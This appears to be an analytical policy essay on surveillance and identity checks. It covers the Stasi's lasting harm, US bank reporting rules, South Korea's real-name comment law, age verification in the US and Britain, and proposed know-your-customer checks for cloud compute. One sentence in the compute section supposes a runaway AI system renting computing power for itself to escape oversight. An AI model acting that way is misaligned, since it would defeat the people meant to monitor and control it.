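Web traffic data cover only months or a few years. To study longer effects, the economists Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch asked in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019) whether parts of East Germany that had more Stasi informers were still different after Germany reunified in 1990. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited ordinary citizens to inform on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

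The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or in economic trouble, so simply comparing counties with many and few informers would mislead. The economists instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a Stasi district border. District offices differed in how heavily they recruited, so two such counties could have quite different numbers of informers just because of the border, while their economies and histories should otherwise have been much the same. The economists combined this comparison with an instrumental variable, a statistical technique that isolates the part of the difference that did not come from conditions in the county itself.

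After reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted each other and institutions less. These counties also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and fewer self-employed people, and the differences lasted. An earlier version of the paper, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also found that people there took part in fewer social activities and were more likely to move away during the 1990s and 2000s.

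This is the strongest evidence that surveillance can damage a society for decades. The design has one obvious weakness. Besides its own Stasi office, each East German district had its own party leaders and economic administration, which could themselves have left lasting differences between districts.

An open society should expect much less damage from its own surveillance. The Stasi worked for a dictatorship, and nobody could take it to court or vote out the government that ran it. An informer's report could end someone's career, deny them a university place, or send them to prison. The informer might also be a close friend, which made the betrayal personal in a way that a database of phone calls is not. The East German results are therefore a reasonable upper bound on the harm, with two reservations.

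The economists compared heavily watched counties with less heavily watched ones, but people in both lived under the Stasi. If a few informers were enough to frighten a whole town, the difference between the counties would understate the total harm. Modern surveillance also reaches more people. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, note that the East German authorities kept files on only a little more than a third of the population, while the NSA's phone database covered nearly every American who made a call. Each person has less to fear from such a database than from a Stasi file.

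### From unread articles to political life

Counts of page views and searches can show a sudden drop in reading about particular subjects, but not who stopped or why it mattered. A 5% drop could mean that many people skipped an article they were only mildly curious about, or that a few students and journalists gave up on serious research, which would be a much greater loss to public debate. Some of the missing readers may also have found the same information on another site and lost very little.

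None of the studies of the 2013 disclosures tracks whether people who avoided an article also skipped a meeting or a vote. Wikipedia's figures do not show which country a reader was in. South Korea's identity rule for online comments offers some evidence about what people write, but that evidence also falls far short of showing a change in a country's politics. The East German study does measure trust in institutions years later, but it covers a society where surveillance could ruin a person's life.

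Evidence from 2013 is also a poor guide to how people treat chatbots. People who open an encyclopedia article reveal a topic, but people who ask a chatbot often explain why they want to know, and may be logged in under their own names. That could make them more cautious. But people who find a chatbot useful every day may stop thinking about who can read their questions.

A chatbot company could test this far better than Penney could. It could require an identity check for a randomly chosen half of its new users, then compare how often each half asked about lawful but sensitive subjects. News events, holidays and changes of device would affect both halves equally, so any difference would be due to the check. The company would also have to count the people who left when asked for their passport, since they may be the ones the check deterred most.

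## Bank identity checks and suspicious activity reports

American banks have reported customers to the government for more than fifty years, and proposals to check the customers of cloud and AI companies borrow heavily from the banks' rules. Those rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets the Treasury order banks to keep records and report transactions. Later rules under the act, called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require a company to establish who its customers are and judge the risk they pose.

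### What a bank has to do

Someone opening a bank account gives a name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a Social Security number, and the bank verifies these details. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who runs it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

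The bank then rates the customer's risk, based on things like line of business, foreign connections and expected payments. A teacher with a monthly salary would normally rate low, and a corner shop that also wires money abroad would rate high. High-risk customers face more questions and closer monitoring. Software compares later transactions with the expected pattern and flags exceptions for the bank's staff.

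Banks mainly file two kinds of report. One is the currency transaction report, or cash report, which covers anyone who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not the bank suspects anything. The form has 57 fields, and a bank must complete it even for a customer it has known for decades. Splitting a deposit to stay under the reporting threshold is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source.

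A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement, and staff write an account of what seemed wrong. The usual minimum is $5,000, or $25,000 if the bank cannot identify a suspect. Both kinds of report go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and 464 agencies can search its database without a warrant.

A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. This secrecy keeps money launderers from emptying the account and destroying evidence, but it also means an innocent customer cannot explain the transaction. Customers cannot sue over a mistaken report either, because federal law protects banks that file these reports.

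Banks therefore have good reason to report too much. Suppose that filing a borderline report costs a bank $200, and failing to file one that later proves important brings a $1 million penalty. The bank saves money by filing whenever it sees more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of that penalty. On these invented figures, a sensible bank would report thousands of innocent transactions for each criminal one. Real penalties can be far larger. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank, after criminals had laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts.

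### From tax evasion to immigration

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Congress that the system has a history of "ever-moving goalposts". Anthony (2026), *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, lists the system's targets as first tax evasion, then drugs and terrorism, and more recently fraud and immigration.

Reporting duties expanded along with the purposes they served. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up each customer's cash transactions over the day. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports, which are much more selective, but the Treasury kept most of its existing cash reporting requirements. The Patriot Act of 2001 added customer identification requirements and extended the system to more kinds of business. About 335,000 institutions and other filers are now registered, including casinos and money-transfer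 shops.

The Patriot Act also let investigators ask thousands of institutions at once whether they held an account for a suspect. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 such requests, of which 58 concerned terrorism and the rest money laundering. The act allowed use beyond terrorism cases from the start, as it did for delayed-notice search warrants.

### How inflation widened the law

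The 1970 act did not set a threshold for cash reports. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never raised it, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Inflation has cut the real value of the $10,000 threshold by almost nine-tenths since 1970, without any vote to lower it. The US consumer price index averaged 38.8 in 1970 and 304.7 in 2023, so $10,000 in 1970 was worth about $78,500 in 2023 dollars. Prices have since risen by nearly a tenth, bringing the equivalent to roughly $85,000 in 2026. Today, $10,000 buys about what $1,200 did in 1970.

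GAO calculated that if the Treasury had adjusted the 1972 threshold for inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014. According to the Cato Institute, Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut cash reports by at least 30%, found in 2001 that their volume was again hampering law enforcement, and ordered a review of the threshold in 2020. Filings still rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023.

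Posner and Vermeule objected that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. A reporting threshold set at a fixed sum of money provides one, because inflation brings more transactions under the law every year unless an official acts to stop it. The Treasury can raise the threshold by regulation, so the obstacles to raising it are inertia and investigators' preferences.

Those investigators have a reasonable argument. In GAO's survey, 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their work. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, add that in 46% of the investigations they opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report below $20,000. But about 65% of all cash reports are below $20,000, so many suspects would have one even if the reports didn't help investigators.

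The government has also lowered the threshold deliberately. In 2025 FinCEN ordered money-services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. One small business expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. Courts in Texas and California blocked the order, and the Texas court thought it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. FinCEN then issued a new order with a $1,000 threshold, covering areas where 3.2 million people live, according to Anthony.

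### *Shultz* and *Miller*

Banks, depositors and civil liberties lawyers challenged the Bank Secrecy Act soon after it took effect. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) and described the cash reports as covering "abnormally large" transactions. Anthony told Congress that the court approved the act only because the reports covered such large transactions, which overstates the point. The court also refused to rule on the depositors' objection to domestic cash reports, because none of them had shown that they made transactions that large.

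A separate opinion by Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, gives Anthony better support. Powell warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because "at some point, governmental intrusion upon these areas would implicate legitimate expectations of privacy." Without these two justices there would have been no majority. Inflation has since caused much of the extension Powell had in mind.

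In *United States v. Miller* (1976), however, Powell wrote the opinion holding that a customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank's records of his account. Treasury agents investigating an untaxed whiskey business in Georgia had used subpoenas to obtain Mitch Miller's records from two banks, which did not tell him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective. The court ruled against him because the records belonged to the banks and a customer takes the risk that a bank will pass on what he reveals to it.

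This is the third-party doctrine that government lawyers later used to justify collecting phone records. There is a reasonable argument for it, since a shopkeeper who sees a customer commit a crime may tell the police, and courts had long let investigators subpoena business records. The argument is less convincing when the government orders the business to create the records. Under *Shultz* the state can require a bank to keep a copy of a cheque, and under *Miller* the person who wrote it cannot object when the state asks for the copy. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Miller*, also doubted that people share this information by choice, because they can hardly take part in economic life without a bank account.

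Congress partly reversed *Miller* in 1978 by requiring federal agencies, in many cases, to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, but it exempted the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act. When the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine for mobile-phone location records in 2018, it said it was leaving *Miller* in place.

### Testing Cato's figures

Cato bases its case against the system on three figures from a single year: $59 billion in costs, 28.7 million reports, and 275 tax-agency investigations that began with a report.

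The total of about 28.7 million reports is correct, but the description of them is misleading. Only 4.8 million, about one in six, were suspicious activity reports. Banks and other financial businesses filed those, along with 21.5 million cash reports. Most of the other 2.4 million were declarations of foreign accounts, which the account holders file themselves.

Cato's $59 billion cost figure comes from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance products. It covers all financial-crime compliance, including checking customers against sanctions lists. Based on FinCEN's estimates, each cash report costs about $3.40, while some banks told GAO that the cost was as high as $81. At those rates, 21.5 million cash reports cost between $73 million and $1.7 billion. Even the higher amount is about 3% of $59 billion, so if Cato's total is roughly right, most of the money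 is spent on other work, such as identity checks, monitoring software and staff who investigate alerts.

The figure of 275 investigations in Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) is too low. The paper assumed, based on earlier years, that the IRS had opened 2,631 criminal investigations. The IRS found that 11.7% of its investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, which would make 308. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report, which gives 275, so the paper seems to have left out the cases that began with other reports. The actual number of investigations was 2,792 (IRS Criminal Investigation, *IRS-CI Annual Report 2025*, 2025), so about 327 began with a Bank Secrecy Act report.

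This correction hardly changes the argument, but the figure is more informative when split by type of report. About 292 of the 327 investigations began with a suspicious activity report, or roughly one for every 16,000 such reports filed that year. About 30 began with a cash report, or roughly one for every 700,000. A suspicious activity report was therefore some forty times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation.

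### What investigators get from the reports

Cato compares reports available to hundreds of agencies with the work of one agency, and counts only the cases that a report started. The IRS replies that 88.6% of its investigations in 2025 had a report on the main subject, and that its investigators searched the database in 94% of cases. The FBI arrested 5,957 people that year who were "tied to" reports. Anthony puts the share of suspicious activity reports that concern terrorism at only 0.013%, but the FBI linked reports to 15% of its active international terrorism investigations.

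But a link between a suspect and a report does not mean the report helped. Banks will probably have filed cash reports on a restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud simply because restaurants take cash. Agencies can show how often they search the database much more easily than what they would have missed without it.

GAO's survey comes closest to answering that question. About 90% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports in place of cash reports, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient. For ordinary bank records, the figures were 91% and 51%. These are investigators' own estimates, but investigators have an incentive to defend a free source of information, so their admission that cash reports are largely replaceable is fairly credible. There is less evidence on whether they could do without suspicious activity reports.

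Investigators read few of the cash reports. They used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. Counting both methods, investigators opened fewer than 3% of the reports in 2023. These counts include pages that an investigator loaded but never read, and leave out report details that appeared in a list of search results.

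The strongest argument for the reports is that they show where a suspect banks. An investigator can subpoena an account only after finding it, and about three-quarters of agencies considered the unique account information in cash reports very important. The same argument supports identity checks, since a false name hides whose account it is. The government could keep those checks and still abolish most cash reports.

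Authorities seize little money compared with what the rules cost. IRS cases involving bank reports led to $454 million in forfeitures over three years, or about $150 million a year. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of laundered money worldwide, probably about 0.2%. Neither figure measures deterrence. If a drug dealer keeps cash in a garage because a bank would ask questions, the rules have made crime harder without producing a case or a seizure.

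Better evidence should exist by now, because a 2020 law requires the Justice Department to report each year on what the bank reports achieve. Anthony told Congress that these statistics could not be found. GAO found that the department sent its first report to the Treasury in 2022, but that the second contained no results for cash reports. FinCEN relies partly on a survey in which about 90% of users call the data valuable, but it warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

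### Closed accounts

A bank that sees a customer as risky can report the customer, pay for closer monitoring, or close the account. Closing the account is often cheapest. A customer who loses an account this way may be honest, and may get no useful explanation because the bank cannot reveal a suspicious activity report.

Charities that work in war zones are likely to draw bank scrutiny because they send money to places where armed groups operate. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported banking problems. Delayed transfers were much more common than account closures, which affected about 6%, but a delay can still be serious for a charity paying for food or fuel.

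Foreign governments can exploit banks' caution. Russia labelled the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by opposition leader Alexei Navalny, a terrorist organisation, and one of its employees then lost a bank account in the United States. Félix Maradiaga, who organised peaceful protests against Nicaragua's government, also lost banking services. Anthony (2026) blames the Bank Secrecy Act for both cases. American law does not oblige banks to accept a dictatorship's list of terrorists, but a bank can avoid almost all the risk of ignoring an alarming search result by dropping the customer.

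The rules also affect how honest people use cash. Bank staff told GAO that some customers, when asked for personal details, cancel a large transaction or split it into smaller ones. Splitting it may be a crime, and the bank must then file a suspicious activity report on someone who may only have wanted privacy.

Migrants now face a more deliberate form of exclusion. In May 2026 President Trump ordered regulators to treat customers' immigration status as a possible financial risk. The order did not impose compulsory citizenship checks, which banks had lobbied hard against (KSAT, *Trump orders banks to take a closer look at clients' citizenship*, 2026). But Trump said that accounts "being used to enable Illegal Immigration" would be shut down (Latin Times, *Trump Moves to Restrict Financial Access for Undocumented Migrants*, 2026).

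The order lists the use of an individual taxpayer identification number as a warning sign. The IRS issues these numbers to people who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number. According to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Calls for Stricter Vetting by Financial Institutions* (2026), the order acknowledges that the numbers help people pay their taxes. Banks may therefore single out people for registering to pay tax, even though Congress created the reporting system partly to catch tax evaders.

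In June, FinCEN and other regulators asked banks to mark suspicious activity reports about unauthorised work with a new search term, which makes the customers named in them easier to find. Immigration advocates expect the policy to drive people out of the banking system. Measuring how many leave will be hard because banks have never recorded their customers' immigration status.

### Who benefits from the retreats

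The government has retreated most clearly on company ownership. From January 2024, many American companies had to tell FinCEN who really owned them, so that criminals could not hide behind shell companies. Business groups sued, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. It made the change final in August 2026, although federal investigators had been asking for the data, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers, but no longer have to ask again each time the same company opens another account.

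The ownership register, like the British identity card of 2006, was easy to abandon because it was new and few people depended on it. In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a 2020 proposal, which never took effect, that would have made banks keep records of some cross-border transfers starting at $250. The threshold remains $3,000 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026)).

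Changes to the core of the system are still proposals. In April FinCEN proposed that supervisors focus more on significant or systemic failures and less on technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). This could help innocent customers more than a higher cash threshold would, because banks would have less incentive to report every borderline case.

A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, prefers to combine higher thresholds with credit for how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). His approach would spare established businesses a lot of reporting but do little for a recent immigrant opening a first account.

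Waldron's objection to the image of balance applies here too, because the government is relaxing the rules for some people while tightening them for others. Company owners and banks, who can lobby and sue, have won most of the relief. On 17 November FinCEN proposed that banks stop accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. It would also confirm that banks may ask owners about their immigration status. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

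## Names and age checks online: South Korea's 2007 law and its successors

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring people to verify their names before commenting on its largest websites, so that victims of abuse could trace the author, much as banks' name checks let investigators trace money. The rule lasted five years, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects. No other democracy copied it closely, but many American states and Britain now require websites to check visitors' ages. These checks serve a different purpose but raise some of the same problems.

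### From election forums to 167 websites

The first version of the law protected politicians. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* traces it to a 2004 change in election law, made when incumbents were worried about how online comments might affect their results. Anyone posting on an election-related site had to enter their resident registration number, South Korea's national identity number.

Around 2005, a series of online attacks on private individuals broadened the debate over identity checks. In one, a passenger photographed a young woman who had refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. Within days, strangers had identified her and were asking about her relatives. In January 2007, parliament extended identity checks to large general websites, hoping people would write more carefully if victims could find and sue them.

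The Constitutional Court of Korea described the system in detail in its 2012 decision striking it down. At first the rule applied to portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and to news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites under the rule rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009 and 167 in 2010.

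Commenters could still appear under a nickname, but the website usually asked a credit-rating agency to confirm their real name against a resident number, phone number or credit card. The website had to keep the verification record until six months after the comment was taken down, or indefinitely if it never was. Private companies held the names, but investigators could ask for them.

### What happened to the insults

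A study by the South Korean regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). The figure is probably in percentage points, but the effect is small either way.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger change. They searched about two million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames for 34 swear words. They compared the 60 days before and the 60 days after the law took effect with the same periods in 2006, when the rules did not change.

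| Posts per month | 2007, before the law | 2007, after | 2006, earlier period | 2006, later period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 19.0% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| More than 15 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| All users | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |

The share of posts with swear words fell by about 1.5 percentage points, whereas it had risen in the same season the year before. The fall is not far from the regulator's figure of 0.9 points, but it amounts to more than a quarter of the original share. Cho and Kim found no clear change on a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, which makes it more likely that the law caused the fall on the first forum.

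Individual users, however, hardly changed. Of the people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after. The equivalent figure for 2006 was 30%. Repeat swearing dropped among people who had posted only once and rose among the heaviest posters, the opposite of what the table suggests, though these groups are small. The most likely explanation is that the law had more effect on who posted than on how they wrote.

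Some people also wrote less. Average daily posts on the nickname forum fell 16%, from 462 in the three weeks before the law to 388 in the three weeks after, while the number of people posting barely changed. Posting then grew strongly over the next six months, which included a presidential election, so any chilling effect was either brief or too small to distinguish from the effect of the campaign.

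Cho and Kim also counted 52 "slanderous" expressions, including a vulgar nickname for the president. A drop in their use is a success if the aim is politeness. But mocking the president is political speech, and an open society should worry if people stop doing it because the website has their identity number.

### Foreign sites

The rule was hard to apply to foreign companies. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) describes how YouTube avoided it in 2009 by switching off uploads for users whose country setting was Korea. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), Facebook and Twitter were exempt while their local competitors Cyworld, Naver and Daum had to comply.

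The Constitutional Court concluded that the law was driving Koreans to foreign sites. That is plausible, but the judgment gives no figures, and Facebook and Twitter were growing quickly in countries without such a law.

### The 2011 breach and the 2012 ruling

In July 2011 hackers reportedly stole the details of about 35 million users of Cyworld and Nate, a social network and a portal run by the same company. Critics blamed the identity law for creating such a valuable target. The law was partly responsible because it made it harder for websites to stop checking identities, but most large South Korean sites already checked them at sign-up before 2007.

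Three would-be commenters and an online newspaper had already challenged the rule, and on 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously for them. It used a proportionality test, under which a measure must have a legitimate aim, be able to serve it, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and bring benefits that outweigh the harm.

The rule passed the first two parts. Preventing defamation is a legitimate aim, and people who know they can be traced may well take more care.

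It failed the third because police could often trace an abusive commenter through an internet address, and websites could take down illegal posts. Someone determined to hide could also use another person's name and number. The court thought the law was far too broad, since its wording covered people who only read comments, and objected that it "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

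On the last part, the court found that the law had little benefit compared with its harm. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in abuse. People unsure what the law prohibited would probably stay silent, and foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident number could not comment at all. Stored records could leak, or investigators could use them for unrelated purposes.

The court offered no data for its claim about silence, and Cho and Kim's figures support it only weakly. The court's reasoning on less intrusive methods is stronger. Its preferred alternative still let the police find people who broke the law, so the judges were not defending perfect anonymity.

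Parts of the system lasted longer. The court struck down the original rule for election periods only in 2021. In 2022 it voted 5–4 to keep identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Age checks in American states

Age-verification laws are meant to protect children, mostly from pornography, not to fight terrorism or crime. They also require less information than the Korean law did, since a website needs to know only that a visitor is an adult. But many people prove their age with a document that also shows their name, so these laws are the best modern test of what users do when a website asks for identification.

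Louisiana's age-check law took effect in January 2023, and 25 states had such a law by January 2026. Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google data to compare states that passed an age-verification law with a weighted mix of states that did not. Three months later, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%. Searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, were up 23.6%. Each percentage is measured from a different starting point, so the figures cannot show how many people moved from one site to another.

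Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed people's actual browsing, using a panel of about 550,000 computers and phones. For every 100 hours that users had spent on the top 25 pornography sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that never complied, and stayed there
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 moved to sites that did not comply
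- 10 stopped

The law therefore removed only about a fifth of the time spent on the sites that complied. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from visits that continued after a block rather than observing it directly. The panel also misses private browsing and consists mostly of desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. Still, the study is much better evidence of displacement than anything from South Korea.

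The study has two limits as a test of identity checks. Pornhub shut out even adults who were willing to show a driving licence, so the study mainly measures the response to a block. The panel also contains no devices owned by minors, the people the laws are meant to protect. Adults under 25 were less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to stop watching, which suggests that teenagers would also get around the restrictions. But time on pornography sites fell more on desktop computers in homes with children, which suggests the opposite.

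### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law by 6 votes to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) takes the ruling as a sign that the United States will keep compulsory age checks.

The result depended on the court's choice of intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. The Korean court had asked a similar question about commenters, and the government lost on it. Under strict scrutiny, evidence that most viewing continues elsewhere would be far more damaging to a law.

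*Paxton* concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from children. It did not decide whether a state can demand identification from adults who want to discuss politics. According to Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, courts have delayed many of the state laws on social media but have let several take effect while the cases continue.

### Britain since July 2025

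Britain is a better test, because Pornhub and most other large sites there introduced checks instead of blocking everyone. The duty took effect on 25 July 2025. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, counted more than 69 million checks completed at 32 services in the following months, 23 times as many as in the previous half-year. Most people on pornography sites chose to have software estimate their age from their face, which does not require a name.

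By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages and another ten blocked British visitors. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks. It was broadly stable on average at sites without them, though one of these grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. The number of sites with checks in the top 100 has been falling since January because sites without checks are climbing the rankings.

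Many adults turned to VPNs at first. Daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to 1.5 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November, according to Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*. Measuring only the first month would therefore have overstated the lasting shift to VPNs.

Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14, so Britain has direct evidence on minors, which the American studies lack. In one month, 8% visited a pornography site. About half of those children reached only sites with age checks, and nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, often too short to pass a check. The other half visited at least one site without age checks. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub before the checks were introduced, and visited 25 different sites afterwards.

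Just 5% of children said they had used a VPN to get round an age limit, though some may not have admitted it. The checks therefore seem to deter many younger children but to do much less to stop determined teenagers. Ofcom found no fall in the overall share of children who came across harmful content online, including on social media.

Britain's age checks are now spreading to ordinary services. In June 2026 the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media sites, probably from spring 2027. In October, Ofcom set out which age checks would be good enough (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*). South Korea's rule also began with one kind of website and then expanded. In Britain, the new purpose of the checks is at least public, and Parliament can debate it before the ban starts.

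### Stolen identity documents

Estimating age from a face lets most users pass a check without giving their names, but it sometimes classifies adults as children. Those adults may have to send an identity document to appeal, so appeals can create a collection of passports and driving licences even though most users never send one. In 2025 hackers broke into a company that worked for Discord, a chat service, and exposed about 70,000 government identity documents, which Kolas says users had submitted for such appeals.

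A much larger breach, at IDScan, came to light in September 2026. The American company checks customers' documents for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. In a filing with the Illinois attorney general, IDScan put the number of people affected at 13 to 15 million and said that hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The company did not explain how it reached this preliminary estimate.

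The hackers claimed far more. Their website offered more than 153 million scanned licences from the United States and Canada, and they said they had been inside the system for a year. Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026) describes how the journalist Brian Krebs found his own record there, along with those of others who had agreed to let him look. This proves that the data were real but doesn't confirm the number of licences. Repeated scans of the same customers could account for some of the gap.

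IDScan mostly checks people at a door or counter, so nobody has linked its breach to online age laws. But the danger is the same whenever a company keeps documents after checking them. IDScan stored scans to verify later visits, and South Korean law required websites to keep identity records. Deleting the document after the check would remove most of that risk. Cryptographic proofs of age could let websites verify age without seeing the document at all, though somebody would still have to check it once.

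## Monitoring computing power: customer checks at cloud firms and location tracking of chips

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies own or rent out that many. A government that wants to know who is building these models therefore has far fewer parties to check than a website that verifies the ages of millions of visitors. For this reason, many plans for monitoring AI development start with compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Some would require cloud companies to check who rents their chips, and others would track where the chips are.

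### Why compute can be monitored

Advanced chips are easier to monitor than trained models, which are files that people can copy endlessly. The chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers, and a cluster big enough for frontier training fills a data centre. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010. Chips had not become cheaper nearly as fast, so most developers rent them.

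Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip. They can multiply those hours by the chip's speed to estimate how many operations a customer has run, without looking at the customer's data.

It is harder to tell what the computing was for. Training a model and running one for the public both keep many chips busy, although how the customer wants the chips networked gives some indication of which it is. The big cloud companies also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while processing it, so their own staff cannot read it.

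### A bank-style check for cloud customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules to any customer whose use passes a compute threshold. The companies would collect the customer's registration papers, tax number and list of directors, and each beneficial owner's home address, date of birth, nationality and identity number. The customer would also explain in general terms what the computing was for. The companies would watch for usage that did not fit the explanation, and report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile.

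Banks already ask companies for much of this information. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity could also make it harder for a runaway AI system to rent computing power for itself, a benefit with no parallel in banking.

The high-risk profiles are more troubling. They would cover companies under American sanctions or export restrictions, but could also include companies with unclear funding or with a director who works with a research institution in a "country of concern". A start-up whose chief scientist held a post at a Chinese university might match. A cloud company might turn such a customer away because investigating would cost more, as some banks do with customers they see as risky.

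In response to worries about privacy and cost, Egan and Heim argue that cloud companies already hold the usage data for billing and that very few customers would face the checks. They suggested setting the threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of models would have exceeded it in 2023.

The point about numbers is strong as long as the threshold stays high. The point about billing data is weaker, because the phone records the NSA collected in bulk were also ordinary business records. Egan and Heim's scheme would leave most records with the cloud companies and send the government only high-risk cases, so it resembles suspicious activity reporting much more than bulk collection.

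It would also have some of the banks' problems. Egan and Heim expected some developers to split a large project between several cloud companies, as some bank customers do with cash deposits. To address this, they proposed that cloud companies share information about customers, which would give more companies access to the records and might conflict with antitrust law. The full scheme remains a proposal, but the government has gone further with foreign customers.

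### The rules for foreign customers

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draw up identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, mainly to deter hackers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for the companies to also report foreigners who used their services to train potentially dangerous models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that combined the two.

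Lu (2025) describes the proposal in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal. Cloud companies would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", which included spreading misinformation. A report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. The proposal did not explain how a company should judge whether a model could help with such activity. A rule about foreigners also affects citizens, because a company cannot know which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

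On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports. The rule was still a draft when Lu wrote in late 2025. When the department returned to the subject a year later, it used export controls instead.

US export controls already restricted sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

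The department went ahead without it and issued a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gave the purpose as stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

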